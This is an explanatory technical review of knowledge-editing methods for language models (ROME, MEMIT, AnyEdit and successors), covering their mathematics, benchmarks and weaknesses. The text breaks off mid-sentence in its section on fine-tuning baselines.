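# Tat-Seng Chua and collaborators on knowledge editing in language models: AnyEdit and related work

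## How a fact is edited inside a language model

Tat-Seng Chua is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS), founding dean of its School of Computing and co-director of NExT, a joint research centre with Tsinghua University. The NUS School of Computing staff page, *CHUA Tat Seng*, lists multimodal foundation models, responsible AI and conversational search among Chua's research interests.

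Knowledge editing changes a trained model's answer on a chosen matter through a small, targeted change to its weights (the numbers set by training), without retraining it. In *AnyEdit* (2025), Jiang, Fang and six colleagues, including Chua, argue that the usual editing methods fail on long texts, code and mathematics, and they offer a remedy. Houcheng Jiang, Junfeng Fang and Xiang Wang, who all worked on *AnyEdit*, also co-wrote two other papers on editing, *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) and *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Neither Chua nor Xiangnan He, another *AnyEdit* author, co-wrote those two.

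AnyEdit gives the example of a model trained on old text that answers "Tokyo" when asked "Where were the latest Olympics held?" The answer should be "Paris", taking the Olympics to mean the Summer Games. Retraining the whole model to correct one fact would be far too expensive. Fine-tuning, a little more training on the new fact, is cheaper but tends to damage other answers. Most of the methods covered here instead use an approach called locate-then-edit. They find where the model processes the fact, compute an internal state for that place that leads to the new answer, and change the weights so that the model produces that state by itself.

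### What the model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So "the model answers Tokyo" means only that the model assigns "Tokyo" a high probability after the question.

Between input and output the model represents each token as a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to it:

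$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of the token at position $t$ after layer $l$. Attention produces $a_t^l$, using information from earlier tokens but not later ones. A feed-forward network produces $m_t^l$, processing each token's state separately. The network has two weight matrices, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, with a nonlinear function between them. The model computes the probabilities from the last token's hidden state in the top layer.

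Layers only add to a running sum, so a change to the state of "Olympics" in a middle layer continues into the layers above, and attention can carry it to later tokens. An edit at one word can therefore alter an answer that comes several words later.

### Locating the fact

The editor writes the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and, for example, changes (Olympics, were held in, Tokyo) to (Olympics, were held in, Paris). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model handles such a triple, and an editing method called ROME.

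Causal tracing runs the model repeatedly on the same prompt, such as "The latest Olympics were held in". In the clean run, the researcher records every hidden state and the probability of "Tokyo", the old fact to be located. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent "Olympics", and the probability of "Tokyo" drops. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but copies one clean hidden state back in, at one token and one layer, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Repeating this for each token and layer shows which states matter.

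Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect seems to come through the feed-forward networks, since restoring their output around the same location recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

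In "Where were the latest Olympics held?" the word "held" comes after "Olympics", so the state at "Olympics" cannot depend on it. The model must therefore retrieve facts about the Games before it reaches the part of the question that determines which fact is needed. This fits the mechanism that Meng and colleagues propose, in which the middle layers gather properties of the subject and attention in higher layers copies information to the end of the prompt.

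A trace shows that a state affects the answer, but not that the weights beside it store the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also tried their edits at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, but generalization peaked at layer 18 rather than 15, so the results match the trace closely but not exactly. Later methods edit a range of layers, such as layers 4 to 8 for AnyEdit on Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

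### Keys, values and the added vector

A matrix can act as a memory for pairs of vectors, an idea older than language models. Multiplying the matrix by one vector, the key, gives the other, the value. Locate-then-edit treats $W_{\text{out}}$ as such a memory. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W_{\text{out}}$ at the token "Olympics", and the value $v = W_{\text{out}}k$ is what the feed-forward network then adds to the hidden state.

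The key is easy to get by running the model and reading off the vector. ROME averages this vector over 50 short random texts placed before the subject, so that the key represents the subject rather than one particular sentence.

The new value takes a search. The editor looks for a vector $\delta$ which, added to the hidden state of "Olympics", makes "Paris" likely:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\hat\delta}\left(-\log P_{f(h_t+\hat\delta)}[\,Y \mid X\,]\right)$$

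$X$ is the question, $Y$ is "Paris", and $f(h_t+\hat\delta)$ is the model running with a trial vector $\hat\delta$ added at the chosen place. The quantity in brackets shrinks as the probability of "Paris" grows. Gradient descent searches for a good $\hat\delta$ by repeatedly calculating which small change to each of its numbers would raise that probability most, then taking a step in that direction. AnyEdit takes 25 steps on Llama3-8B-Instruct.

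Without a constraint, the search could find a vector that makes the model output "Paris" but corrupts everything else it has stored about the Olympics. To prevent this, ROME penalizes any change in how the model continues a phrase like "Olympics is a", and AnyEdit uses the same type of penalty.

No weight has changed yet. The model answers "Paris" only while $\delta$ is inserted by hand, and goes back to "Tokyo" when it is removed. The method also assumes that one vector at one token can encode the whole new answer. That is reasonable for a city but, as Jiang and colleagues argue in AnyEdit, much less so for a page of code.

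### Changing the weights

The last step is to change $W_{\text{out}}$ so that the old key produces the new value, $v + \delta$. This is difficult because every fact in a layer shares the same matrix, so the Olympics fact has no row of its own to overwrite.

The standard answer comes from MEMIT, the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2023. It chooses the new matrix by least squares:

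$$W_1 = \arg\min_{\hat W}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\|\hat W k_i - v_i\|^2\right)$$

$\hat W$ is a candidate matrix. The first sum adds up its squared errors on the $n$ key-value pairs already in the memory, and the second does the same for the $u$ new pairs, including the Olympics pair. The best matrix has the smallest total, so errors on old and new facts count equally.

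This problem has an exact solution, with no further search. The change to add to the old matrix $W_0$ is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $V_1$ are the corresponding new values. $R = V_1 - W_0K_1$ is the difference between what the memory should return for the new keys and what it returns now. $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$ summarizes the old keys $K_0$. The superscript $T$ marks the transpose of a matrix, and $-1$ marks the inverse.

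The old keys can't be listed, because nobody knows everything a model has stored. Meng and colleagues instead estimate $C_0$ from the keys that ordinary text produces, using 100,000 Wikipedia samples, and multiply the average by a number $\lambda$, typically 15,000. "Old facts" in the formula therefore means something like "the directions that keys usually take", so the formula protects rare directions poorly, though it protects common ones well.

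With only one new fact the balance is easy to see. Let $r$ be the gap for the Olympics key $k$, and let $s = k^TC_0^{-1}k$, a number that is large when $k$ is unlike the keys of ordinary text. The formula becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^T}{1+s}$$

and the edit closes a share $s/(1+s)$ of the gap. If $s$ is 9, the memory moves nine tenths of the way to the new value. A larger $\lambda$ makes $C_0$ larger and $s$ smaller, so less of the new fact goes in and the old ones suffer less. The experiments agree: as Meng and colleagues raised $\lambda$, unrelated answers held up better and the new facts took less well, with the best compromise around 10,000.

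The same formula gives the effect on any other key $k'$. Its output changes by $r$ times $k^TC_0^{-1}k'/(1+s)$, which measures how much the two keys overlap. A reworded question about the latest Olympics should produce a similar key and so get the new answer, as intended. The key for a question about some other Games may also overlap with $k$, and then the edit unintentionally shifts its output toward the new answer.

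MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, because smaller changes do less harm. When the layers are 4 to 8, it edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of the needed change, reruns the model, edits layer 5 to supply a quarter of what is left, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the remainder.

### Testing the edit

Researchers judge the result by three measures:

- **Edit success** (efficacy, for short facts) is how closely the answer to the original question matches the target. "Where were the latest Olympics held?" should now give Paris.
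- **Generalization** is how well the edit holds under rewording. "Which city hosted the most recent Olympic Games?" should give Paris too.
- **Locality** (specificity) is how far answers on unrelated matters stay as they were. "Which city hosted the first modern Olympics?" should still give Athens.

The scores depend a good deal on the test set. On zsRE, a set of real questions and answers, "Paris" has to be the model's top choice. On CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME from deliberately false statements, "Paris" only has to be more probable than "Tokyo", even if another word is more probable than both.

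Tests of locality differ even more between datasets. zsRE tests a random unrelated fact, and in the ROME experiments every editing method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model. CounterFact tests neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true, and the same kinds of method scored from 5.5% to 75.4%, against 78.1% before editing. A good locality score on random facts is therefore weak evidence that an edit did no damage. Fine-tuning shows this damage most clearly. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it added every new CounterFact statement but left nearly 90% of the neighbouring questions wrong.

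### ROME, MEMIT and their successors

ROME and MEMIT are older methods, tested on models that are small and old by present standards, but they matter because later methods keep much of their machinery. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two as versions of one objective, which is to preserve the old pairs and memorize the new ones. ROME requires the memory to return exactly the new value. In the formula for one fact, this replaces $1+s$ with $s$ and closes the whole gap. MEMIT accepts a small error, which lets it write thousands of facts in one batch.

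ROME has to edit facts one at a time, and on GPT-J its results were already getting worse at 32 edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, ROME's edit success was 50.2% and MEMIT's was 98.9%. MEMIT also scored 88.6% on generalization and 73.7% on locality. ROME generalized better when there were only a few facts to edit. Meng and colleagues also tested MEMIT on real news by editing the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J. Every edit succeeded, and the model answered 94% of the reworded questions correctly.

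Later work mostly changes one part of the recipe. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an ICLR 2025 paper that Chua co-authored, restricts the weight change to directions that leave stored facts unchanged. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing*, by Jiang and colleagues, computes $\delta$ on the model's original weights, however many edits came before, and changes only the part of the matrix that belongs to the most active neurons. Li and colleagues change more of the recipe by training a second network to produce the weight changes. *GenRecEdit* (2026) applies the recipe to recommender systems, to add new items that they would otherwise handle badly.

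Both original papers acknowledge that editing a triple works in only one direction. A model that now places the latest Olympics in Paris may still fail to answer "Which Games did Paris host most recently?", and the reverse fact needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues add that MEMIT does not cover mathematical or procedural knowledge, which is much of what AnyEdit is meant to edit.

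## The efficacy barrier and AnyEdit's answer to it

The standard method uses one vector at one token, however long the new answer is. Jiang and colleagues call the resulting limit the efficacy barrier. They argue that it arises because the model initially assigns unusual texts a low probability, and an edit at one token has little effect on tokens far away.

### Why one token may not be enough

An edit works if the vector $\delta$ makes the target text more probable than any other text the model could write. Code and mathematical derivations start with a low probability, so $\delta$ has to produce a larger shift. Their parts also depend on one another, so a variable renamed in the second line of a function needs the same new name in the ninth.

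To test this, Jiang and colleagues sampled 200 items from each category of knowledge and edited them into Llama3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT. The items in other formats typically started with a lower probability than the triples did, and their edits fared worse. This is only a correlation, and a low starting probability is more a sign of difficulty than a cause of it. Code tends to be longer than the name of a city, and length alone lowers a text's probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, yet a model that always picks the most likely token would write it perfectly.

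The other premise is that a vector added in the question should lose influence as the answer goes on, because attention tends to link distant tokens weakly. Jiang and colleagues cut their targets to different lengths, edited each version with MEMIT, and used causal tracing to measure how much a disturbance in the question shifted the target's probability. The probability of longer targets shifted less, and their edits worked less well. But the disturbance was random noise, whereas gradient descent chooses $\delta$ for its effect on the answer, so the test probably understates how far into the answer a good $\delta$ can have an effect.

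Tian, He and colleagues (2026), a separate team, provided better evidence in *AnyEdit++*. They measured how strongly the final state of a text's last token responds to small changes in each earlier hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The response was already orders of magnitude weaker for hidden states only a few tokens back. Small changes may not behave like a large $\delta$, but the result supports the same conclusion.

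So it is plausible that MEMIT fails on long texts because it edits one token. It is less clear that every single-token method must fail, and the result for one of AnyEdit's baselines suggests otherwise. UnKE, a method by Deng and colleagues, also chooses one vector at one token (the last token of the question), but then trains a whole layer to produce it. On UnKEBench, a set of long factual answers, UnKE scored 93.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the target, compared with 30.5 for MEMIT and 93.0 for AnyEdit.

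Part of the barrier also comes from a design choice: editors of this kind cap the length of $\delta$. AnyEdit limits it to four times the length of the hidden state. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *μKE* that removing the cap raised edit success but harmed locality.

### What Proposition 1 establishes

Jiang and colleagues state the barrier formally as an upper bound on the success of single-token editing:

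$$\eta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}\left(P_{f(h+\delta)}[Y_i \mid X_i] - \max_{Y' \neq Y_i} P_{f(h+\delta)}[Y' \mid X_i]\right)$$

For each of $N$ edits, the bracket subtracts the probability of the most likely alternative $Y'$ from that of the target $Y_i$. The sign is $+1$ if the target is more probable and $-1$ if it is less probable. The term "upper bound" makes sense in one respect, because the weight update only approximates the state $h+\delta$, so the finished edit will usually do no better than inserting the vector directly.

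The formula defines success but includes neither the length nor the format of the text. Establishing a barrier would require a derivation showing that the bracketed expression turns negative as texts grow, and Jiang and colleagues don't give one. They base their claim that the bound falls with length on the two experiments, which used one editing method on one model. The formula also has a smaller error. If 70 of 100 edits succeed, $\eta$ is 0.4 rather than 0.7, because each failure subtracts one.

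### Editing chunk by chunk

An obvious remedy is to edit several tokens at once. Jiang and colleagues report that the added vectors then interfere with each other, and Su and colleagues also got worse results from optimizing all the vectors together than from taking them in turn. AnyEdit takes them in turn, in four steps:

1. Cut the target text $Y$ into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$, either at a fixed number of tokens or at sentence boundaries. The main experiments used fixed chunks of 40 tokens for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 50 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.
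2. Locate one token for each chunk, the anchor, and use causal tracing to choose the layers.
3. Search for a vector at each anchor that makes its chunk likely.
4. Write all the edited states into the weights with MEMIT's update.

The third step is the search from the previous section, with the earlier chunks added to the question:

$$h'_k = h_k + \arg\min_{\hat\delta}\left(-\log P_{f(h_k+\hat\delta)}[\,Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1}\,]\right)$$

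Here $h_k$ is the anchor's hidden state before the edit and $h'_k$ is its state afterwards.

Jiang and colleagues describe the anchor's position in two ways. In their introduction, they place it at the end of the current chunk, where it steers the model toward the next one. In their account of the method, they place it at the last token of $Y_k$, the chunk the search is trying to produce. Taken literally, the second description can't work, because a hidden state has no effect on earlier tokens. The anchor has to be the token just before the chunk to be produced, and Tian and colleagues and Su and colleagues both describe AnyEdit this way.

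Take a 100-token answer and chunks of 40 tokens. AnyEdit cuts the answer into chunks of 40, 40 and 20 tokens, which need three anchors:

| Chunk to produce | Anchor | Text the model is given during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens 1–40 | Last token of the question | The question |
| Answer tokens 41–80 | Answer token 40 | The question and tokens 1–40 |
| Answer tokens 81–100 | Answer token 80 | The question and tokens 1–80 |

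The last token of the answer is not an anchor because nothing follows it. Each anchor gives one key and one new value, so $K_1$ and $V_1$ in the MEMIT formula have three columns each, and a single batch update writes all three pairs. The extra searches add fairly little time. On UnKEBench, adding chunks to MEMIT raised the average time per text from 16.4 to 21.1 seconds.

During the search, the model is always given the correct earlier text. After editing, it has to generate that text itself, and an error in one chunk changes the context for the next anchor, so the key there may no longer match the stored one. Su and colleagues print a possible example, a poem about rain that they edited into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with AnyEdit. The model reproduced the first line and most of the second, then wrote "so spread" instead of "widespread". The rest was mostly a different poem, with a few phrases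 that matched the target.

### Does the theory cover any knowledge?

Jiang and colleagues support the method with an argument from information theory. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the question is known. If a model gives the same answer to every question, the mutual information is zero.

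The argument starts by equating two goals: making the target probable, and maximizing the mutual information between question and answer given the edited state. The chain rule then splits the mutual information into one term per chunk. After some simplification, each term contains a single edited state:

$$I(X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1};\, Y_k \mid h'_k)$$

This is how much the question and the earlier chunks together reveal about the next chunk once the edited state at its anchor is known. It resembles the search in the third step. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AnyEdit avoids interference between vectors and works at any length.

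The proof has gaps at both stages. In appendix B.2, Jiang and colleagues write the mutual information as a difference,

$$I(X;Y \mid h') = \mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid x, h')] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid h')]$$

and drop the last term because it does not involve the question. But the search is over $h'$, and that term does involve $h'$. Suppose an edit makes the model answer "Paris" to every question. The target is then as probable as it can be, while the mutual information is zero. The two goals differ here on exactly the matter that locality is supposed to test.

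The simplification assumes that later hidden states carry no information about earlier chunks. Later states cannot influence earlier chunks, but they do carry a good deal of information about them, since the model computes the state at token 80, for example, partly from the tokens before it. Treating each edited state as imposed from outside makes the assumption hold, but breaks another assumption in the proof, that a chunk's text already contains everything its edited state could add. An imposed vector cannot be inferred from the text, and later tokens can still access it through attention.

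Appendix B.3 then drops one more term, $I(Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1}; Y_k \mid h'_k)$, on the grounds that the question is given. This term measures how much the earlier chunks alone reveal about the next one. They can reveal a lot in a proof or a program, and knowing the question does not make the term zero.

A much simpler identity would have justified cutting up the search:

$$\log P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$$

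This is exact, so making each chunk likely in turn makes the whole text likely. But a suitable vector may not exist for every chunk, and one weight matrix may not be able to hold all the resulting pairs. Shorter chunks make the vectors easier to find but add more pairs to the matrix. In the AnyEdit experiments, shorter chunks gave better results but took longer, and Jiang and colleagues recommend 40 tokens as a compromise.

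Jiang and colleagues' abstract nevertheless presents the theory as showing AnyEdit's "ability to update any knowledge". The theory motivates the method but does not prove that claim. Its equations also only cover producing a given text after a given question, which is less than "knowledge" suggests. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested edited models on single facts inside the edited texts. On one set of sentence completions, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 19.7 for word overlap after AnyEdit and 17.6 without editing. AnyEdit did better on Jiang and colleagues' own questions about parts of a text, scoring 41.7 on UnKEBench against 22.6 for MEMIT.

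### Where to cut the text

Tian and colleagues keep AnyEdit's procedure but object to its fixed-length chunks. In one of their examples, a cut falls between "6 is the product of" and "2 and 3". In another, it separates a division sign from the number after it. AnyEdit also allows cuts at sentence boundaries, but Tian and colleagues compare their method only with the fixed-length version.

Bad cuts matter, they argue, because all the anchors share one weight matrix. When the model reaches anchor $j$, the update should add that anchor's own vector $\delta_j$. It also adds a share of every other anchor's vector, and Tian and colleagues bound the size of this interference:

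$$\|E^{(j)}\| \le \sum_{t \ne j} \|\delta_t\| \cdot |k_t^T A\, k_j|, \qquad A = \Big(\lambda C + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $\lambda C$ corresponds to MEMIT's $C_0$, and $k_t^T A\,k_j$ measures the overlap between two anchors' keys. For example, suppose there are two keys of length 1 and $\lambda C$ is 0.1 times the identity matrix. If the keys are at right angles, each anchor gets 91% of its own vector and none of the other's. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, each gets 72.5% of its own and 22.5% of the other's.

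The bound is sound, but Tian and colleagues overstate what it implies. They say that the similar keys produced by fixed windows "theoretically guarantee" more interference, but an upper bound cannot guarantee that. They also treat the overlap as proportional to cosine similarity. That holds only if $A$ weights all directions about equally, but real keys are concentrated in some directions far more than others. Similar keys are harmful mainly because the update must also protect old facts. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the least-squares solution can separate very similar keys, though this requires larger changes to the weights.

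Their remedy is to cut where the text surprises the model. The surprise of a token is

$$S(y_t) = -\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

which is high when the model gave the token a low probability. For an answer of $L$ tokens, AnyEdit++ takes the $L/40$ highest peaks, rounded up, and starts a chunk at each. A 100-token answer still gets three chunks, but they might start at tokens 1, 33 and 71. If no peak falls within the first three tokens, the method forces a cut there. The anchor is again the token just before each chunk.

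On EditEverything, the AnyEdit team's own set of mathematics, code, news, poetry and science texts, this lowered the average similarity between chunks of the same text from 0.594 to 0.509. The edits' average BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences match the target, rose from 72.64 to 75.00 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 81.81 to 85.33 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The largest gain was for code on Llama-2-7B, an older model, where the score rose from 50.78 to 70.50. Scores in some categories barely changed, and those for biology and news fell slightly on Qwen.

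These gains may come from where the anchors fall rather than from reduced interference. Cutting at surprising tokens also puts an anchor right before the hardest words, where an edit has the most control, while a fixed window can leave such a word 39 tokens from its anchor. Tian and colleagues make this argument too, but their scores don't separate the two explanations. They also added the same cuts to the fine-tuning method from *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025), but that method already scored above 99 and had almost no room to improve.

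Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, object to the anchors of both AnyEdit and AnyEdit++. The last token of a chunk blends context from many earlier tokens, so its key may closely resemble an average key. Their measure of distinctiveness is, up to a constant, the number $s$ from the one-fact formula in the previous section. When $s$ is low, the same change in output disturbs everything else more. Liu and colleagues therefore cut the text at tokens with distinctive keys. With these cuts instead of fixed windows, EvoEdit, another editing method, scored higher on reworded questions in all six tests, by up to 13.1 points of word overlap after 500 edits in a row. That comparison did not include cuts at surprising tokens, so it supports the objection to AnyEdit more strongly than the one to AnyEdit++.

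### What each vector is trained to do

Su and colleagues raise a different problem. In the 100-token example, AnyEdit trains the vector at the end of the question only on tokens 1–40. Yet that vector is still there when the model writes tokens 41–100, and attention can carry its effect to them. Training all the vectors on the whole text would add a term for each later chunk:

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\,|Y_j|\,\nabla L_{\text{win}}(\delta_j) + \sum_{i=j+1}^{N}\frac{\partial\left(-\log P(Y_i \mid X, Y_{<i})\right)}{\partial \delta_j}\nabla\delta_j\Big]$$

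$M$ is the number of tokens in the target, $N$ is the number of chunks, and $L_{\text{win}}$ is AnyEdit's loss for one chunk. AnyEdit leaves out the inner sum, which is the effect of each vector on later chunks. The proof in appendix B.3 depends on the assumption that this effect is absent once the text is known.

μKE puts it back while still training the vectors one after another. It trains the question's vector on chunk 1, on chunks 1 and 2 together, and on all three, nested like Matryoshka dolls. With equal weights, chunk 1 counts three times, chunk 2 twice and chunk 3 once. The nearest chunk matters most because no later vector can repair it. μKE also adjusts the weights for each text, giving more to the nested targets whose gradients agree least with that of the nearest chunk.

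On UnKEBench with Llama3-8B-Instruct, μKE raised BLEU from 77.9 to 90.2 over the team's own rerun of AnyEdit. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap by the longest shared sequence, rose only from 90.4 to 91.8, and on reworded questions it fell from 80.5 to 77.6. μKE also used smaller chunks, 30 tokens on Llama and 20 on Qwen against AnyEdit's 40 and 50, and smaller chunks help AnyEdit as well. Su and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with 20-token chunks throughout, in which μKE's scores varied less with text length than those of AnyEdit's objective.

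This result complicates the premise about distance, because training a vector on later chunks would make little difference if the vector had almost no effect beyond its own chunk. An early edit may be too weak to produce a distant passage by itself but still strong enough to help or disturb it.

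## How well long edits work, and against what comparison

Jiang and colleagues tested AnyEdit on two existing sets of long texts and one of their own. *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, UnKEBench, along with the editing method UnKE. Its 1,000 texts, each about a paragraph long, are counterfactual, so a model that gives one of them has almost certainly learned it from the edit. One text describes Maurice Le Boucher as the organist at St. Mary's Church in his hometown. For each text, ChatGPT wrote a main question, a reworded version of it, and sub-questions about single facts. After the edit, the model should answer the main question with the whole text.

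Each text in AKEW, the second set, is a triple expanded into a paragraph. One edit makes Sheffield the twin city of Wellington, in a text that also covers Sheffield's industry and its history since the 12th century. The longest AKEW text has 156 tokens. Jiang and colleagues wanted longer and more varied texts, so they built EditEverything, with entries of up to 458 tokens. They took school mathematics, short Python programs and chemistry problems from existing datasets, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write news stories and poems.

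### What the scores miss

All three sets use measures of similarity between the model's answer and the target. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $a$ and the target $b$, then

$$P = \frac{\ell}{a}, \qquad R = \frac{\ell}{b}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the score is usually $F$, multiplied by 100. BLEU is stricter about exact wording. "BERT Score" in these papers is the similarity between two vectors, one for each whole text, which a small language model computes. (The name usually means a different measure, which compares texts word by word.)

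None of these scores measures factual accuracy. A 50-word answer whose only wrong word is the city the edit was about still gets a ROUGE-L of 98. BERT Score can also be high before any editing. Llama3-8B-Instruct started at 63.2 on UnKEBench, presumably because its wrong answers were on the right topic.

A high mathematics score in these tests does not show that the mathematics is right, because the aim of an edit is to reproduce the target text, even when that text is wrong. One example from Jiang and colleagues asks for $\log_y(x^4)$ when $\log_x(y^3) = 2$. Since $\log_x y$ is 2/3, $\log_y x$ is 3/2 and the answer is 6. The target text misuses a rule and arrives at 3/8. After edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave 6. After AnyEdit, it reproduced the faulty derivation and gave 3/8, which counts as a successful edit.

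People seem to rank the methods in roughly the same order as the scores do. Deng and colleagues had three annotators rate 36 answers per method from 1 to 5, and UnKE averaged 4.78 for correctness against 3.25 for MEMIT. But the sample is small, and those two methods are so far apart that almost any measure would show a difference.

Sub-questions are a harder test. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, UnKE scored 98.7 on ROUGE-L for the main questions but 42.5 for factual correctness on the sub-questions. When Deng and colleagues put the text in the unedited model's prompt instead, it scored 94.6. They liken this to "cheating" because the model's internal knowledge does not change. But it is an obvious alternative for anyone who just wants correct answers, and the AnyEdit experiments do not include it.

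### AnyEdit's results

These are the ROUGE-L scores that Jiang and colleagues report for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The AKEW columns use the part of the set based on CounterFact.

| Method | Weights changed | UnKEBench | UnKEBench, reworded | AKEW | AKEW, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 23.67 | 23.52 | 15.74 | 5.52 |
| MEMIT | Output matrices | 30.49 | 28.65 | 32.20 | 16.09 |
| AlphaEdit | Output matrices | 26.59 | 25.92 | 24.95 | 13.79 |
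| AnyEdit | Output matrices | 92.96 | 85.91 | 95.87 | 46.51 |
| UnKE | One whole layer | 93.33 | 78.42 | 96.37 | 32.89 |
| AnyEdit* | One whole layer | 99.68 | 85.75 | 99.98 | 45.31 |

The 85.91 for AnyEdit comes from the appendix. The main results give 95.60, which the appendix lists as the BERT Score for the same test, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

Jiang and colleagues write that AnyEdit outperforms all baselines across datasets, models and metrics. On the original questions, however, UnKE is slightly ahead of it on Llama. The two are not directly comparable, because UnKE retrains all of layer 7, attention included, while AnyEdit uses MEMIT's update. With $h^*$ as the new state for the last token of the question, the retraining minimizes three errors together:

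$$\sum_{\text{sample texts}}\|f_\theta - f_{\text{old}}\|^2 \;+ \sum_{\text{earlier question tokens}}\|f_\theta - f_{\text{old}}\|^2 \;+\; \|f_\theta(q) - h^*\|^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the output of the retrained layer, $f_{\text{old}}$ is its output before the edit, and $q$ is the question. The first term preserves the layer's output on ordinary text, and the second preserves its output on the rest of the question. When Deng and colleagues left out the second term, BERT Score fell from 99.6 to 21.2.

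AnyEdit* combines this kind of retraining with AnyEdit's chunks, so it should be compared with UnKE, and AnyEdit with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Within each of these groups, the claim holds for all the main results, but not for the sub-questions on AKEW, where AnyEdit* scored 59.0 and UnKE 63.2. Chunks also help one group much more than the other. They add 62 points to MEMIT's score on UnKEBench but only 6 to that of UnKE, which had little room to improve on the original questions.

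Rewording the questions lowers scores much more on AKEW than on UnKEBench. AnyEdit loses about half of its score on AKEW, and AnyEdit* falls from 99.0 to 33.0 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because rewording also lowered the unedited Llama model's BERT Score from 64.0 to 40.2 on AKEW but barely changed it on UnKEBench. The reworded AKEW questions seem to call for a rather different kind of answer.

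Jiang and colleagues report that on EditEverything, MEMIT and AlphaEdit got much worse once targets were longer than 30 tokens, while AnyEdit stayed stable. AnyEdit's largest gains in ROUGE-L were 60.6% for code and 52.4% for news. Editing in chunks with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and UnKE took 24.7% longer on average.

The weak point is the fine-tuning baseline. Jiang and colleagues used a version called FT-L, which scored 11.4 on UnKEBench, less than half the unedited model's score. Training on a text should not make a model worse at producing it, so the result suggests a bad setup rather than a limit of fine-tuning. AnyEdit's comparison also leaves out AdaLoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Deng and colleagues had already scored 92.2 on UnKEBench with it, though on an older model.

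### Fine-tuning with better settings

Xiong and colleagues, a Soochow University team that included no AnyEdit authors, addressed this problem in June 2025. They also saw that long-text editing had no good test of locality. Deng and colleagues had used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, on which the methods barely differ. In Xiong and colleagues' run on AKEW, the largest drop in accuracy was 1.17 points.

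They therefore added three checks to each edit: a Wikipedia passage on a related subject that does not contain the edited facts, a random passage, and an unrelated short fact. The resulting sets, UnKEBench-Loc and AKEW-Loc, have 5,925 checks. Locality is the similarity between the model's outputs before and after the edit, so an unedited model scores 100. This measure is much more sensitive than MMLU, but harmless changes of wording also lower the score.

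Xiong and colleagues then varied four settings of fine-tuning on AKEW-Loc with Llama3-8B-Instruct. Each score below is the average of the ROUGE-L scores for the original questions, the reworded questions and locality.

- **Loss.** FT-L computes the loss on one token only. Using every token of the target raised the average from 21.6 to 71.3.
- **Layers.** Training the output matrix in one layer gave 71.3, and training it in all layers gave 17.9.
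- **Component.** Within a single layer, training two attention matrices instead of the output matrix gave 70.2, so this choice mattered little.
- **Chat template.** Instruction-tuned models expect certain markers around the user's message. Including them raised AdaLoRA from 56.3 to 70.6. Xiong and colleagues also report a gain of 28 points for plain fine-tuning, but the row without the template repeats, number for number, AlphaEdit's scores for another model and dataset, so that gain is unreliable.

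The best version, FT-UKE, trains one output matrix in one layer on all target tokens, with the chat template. It is easy to see why the loss matters so much. A step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix by

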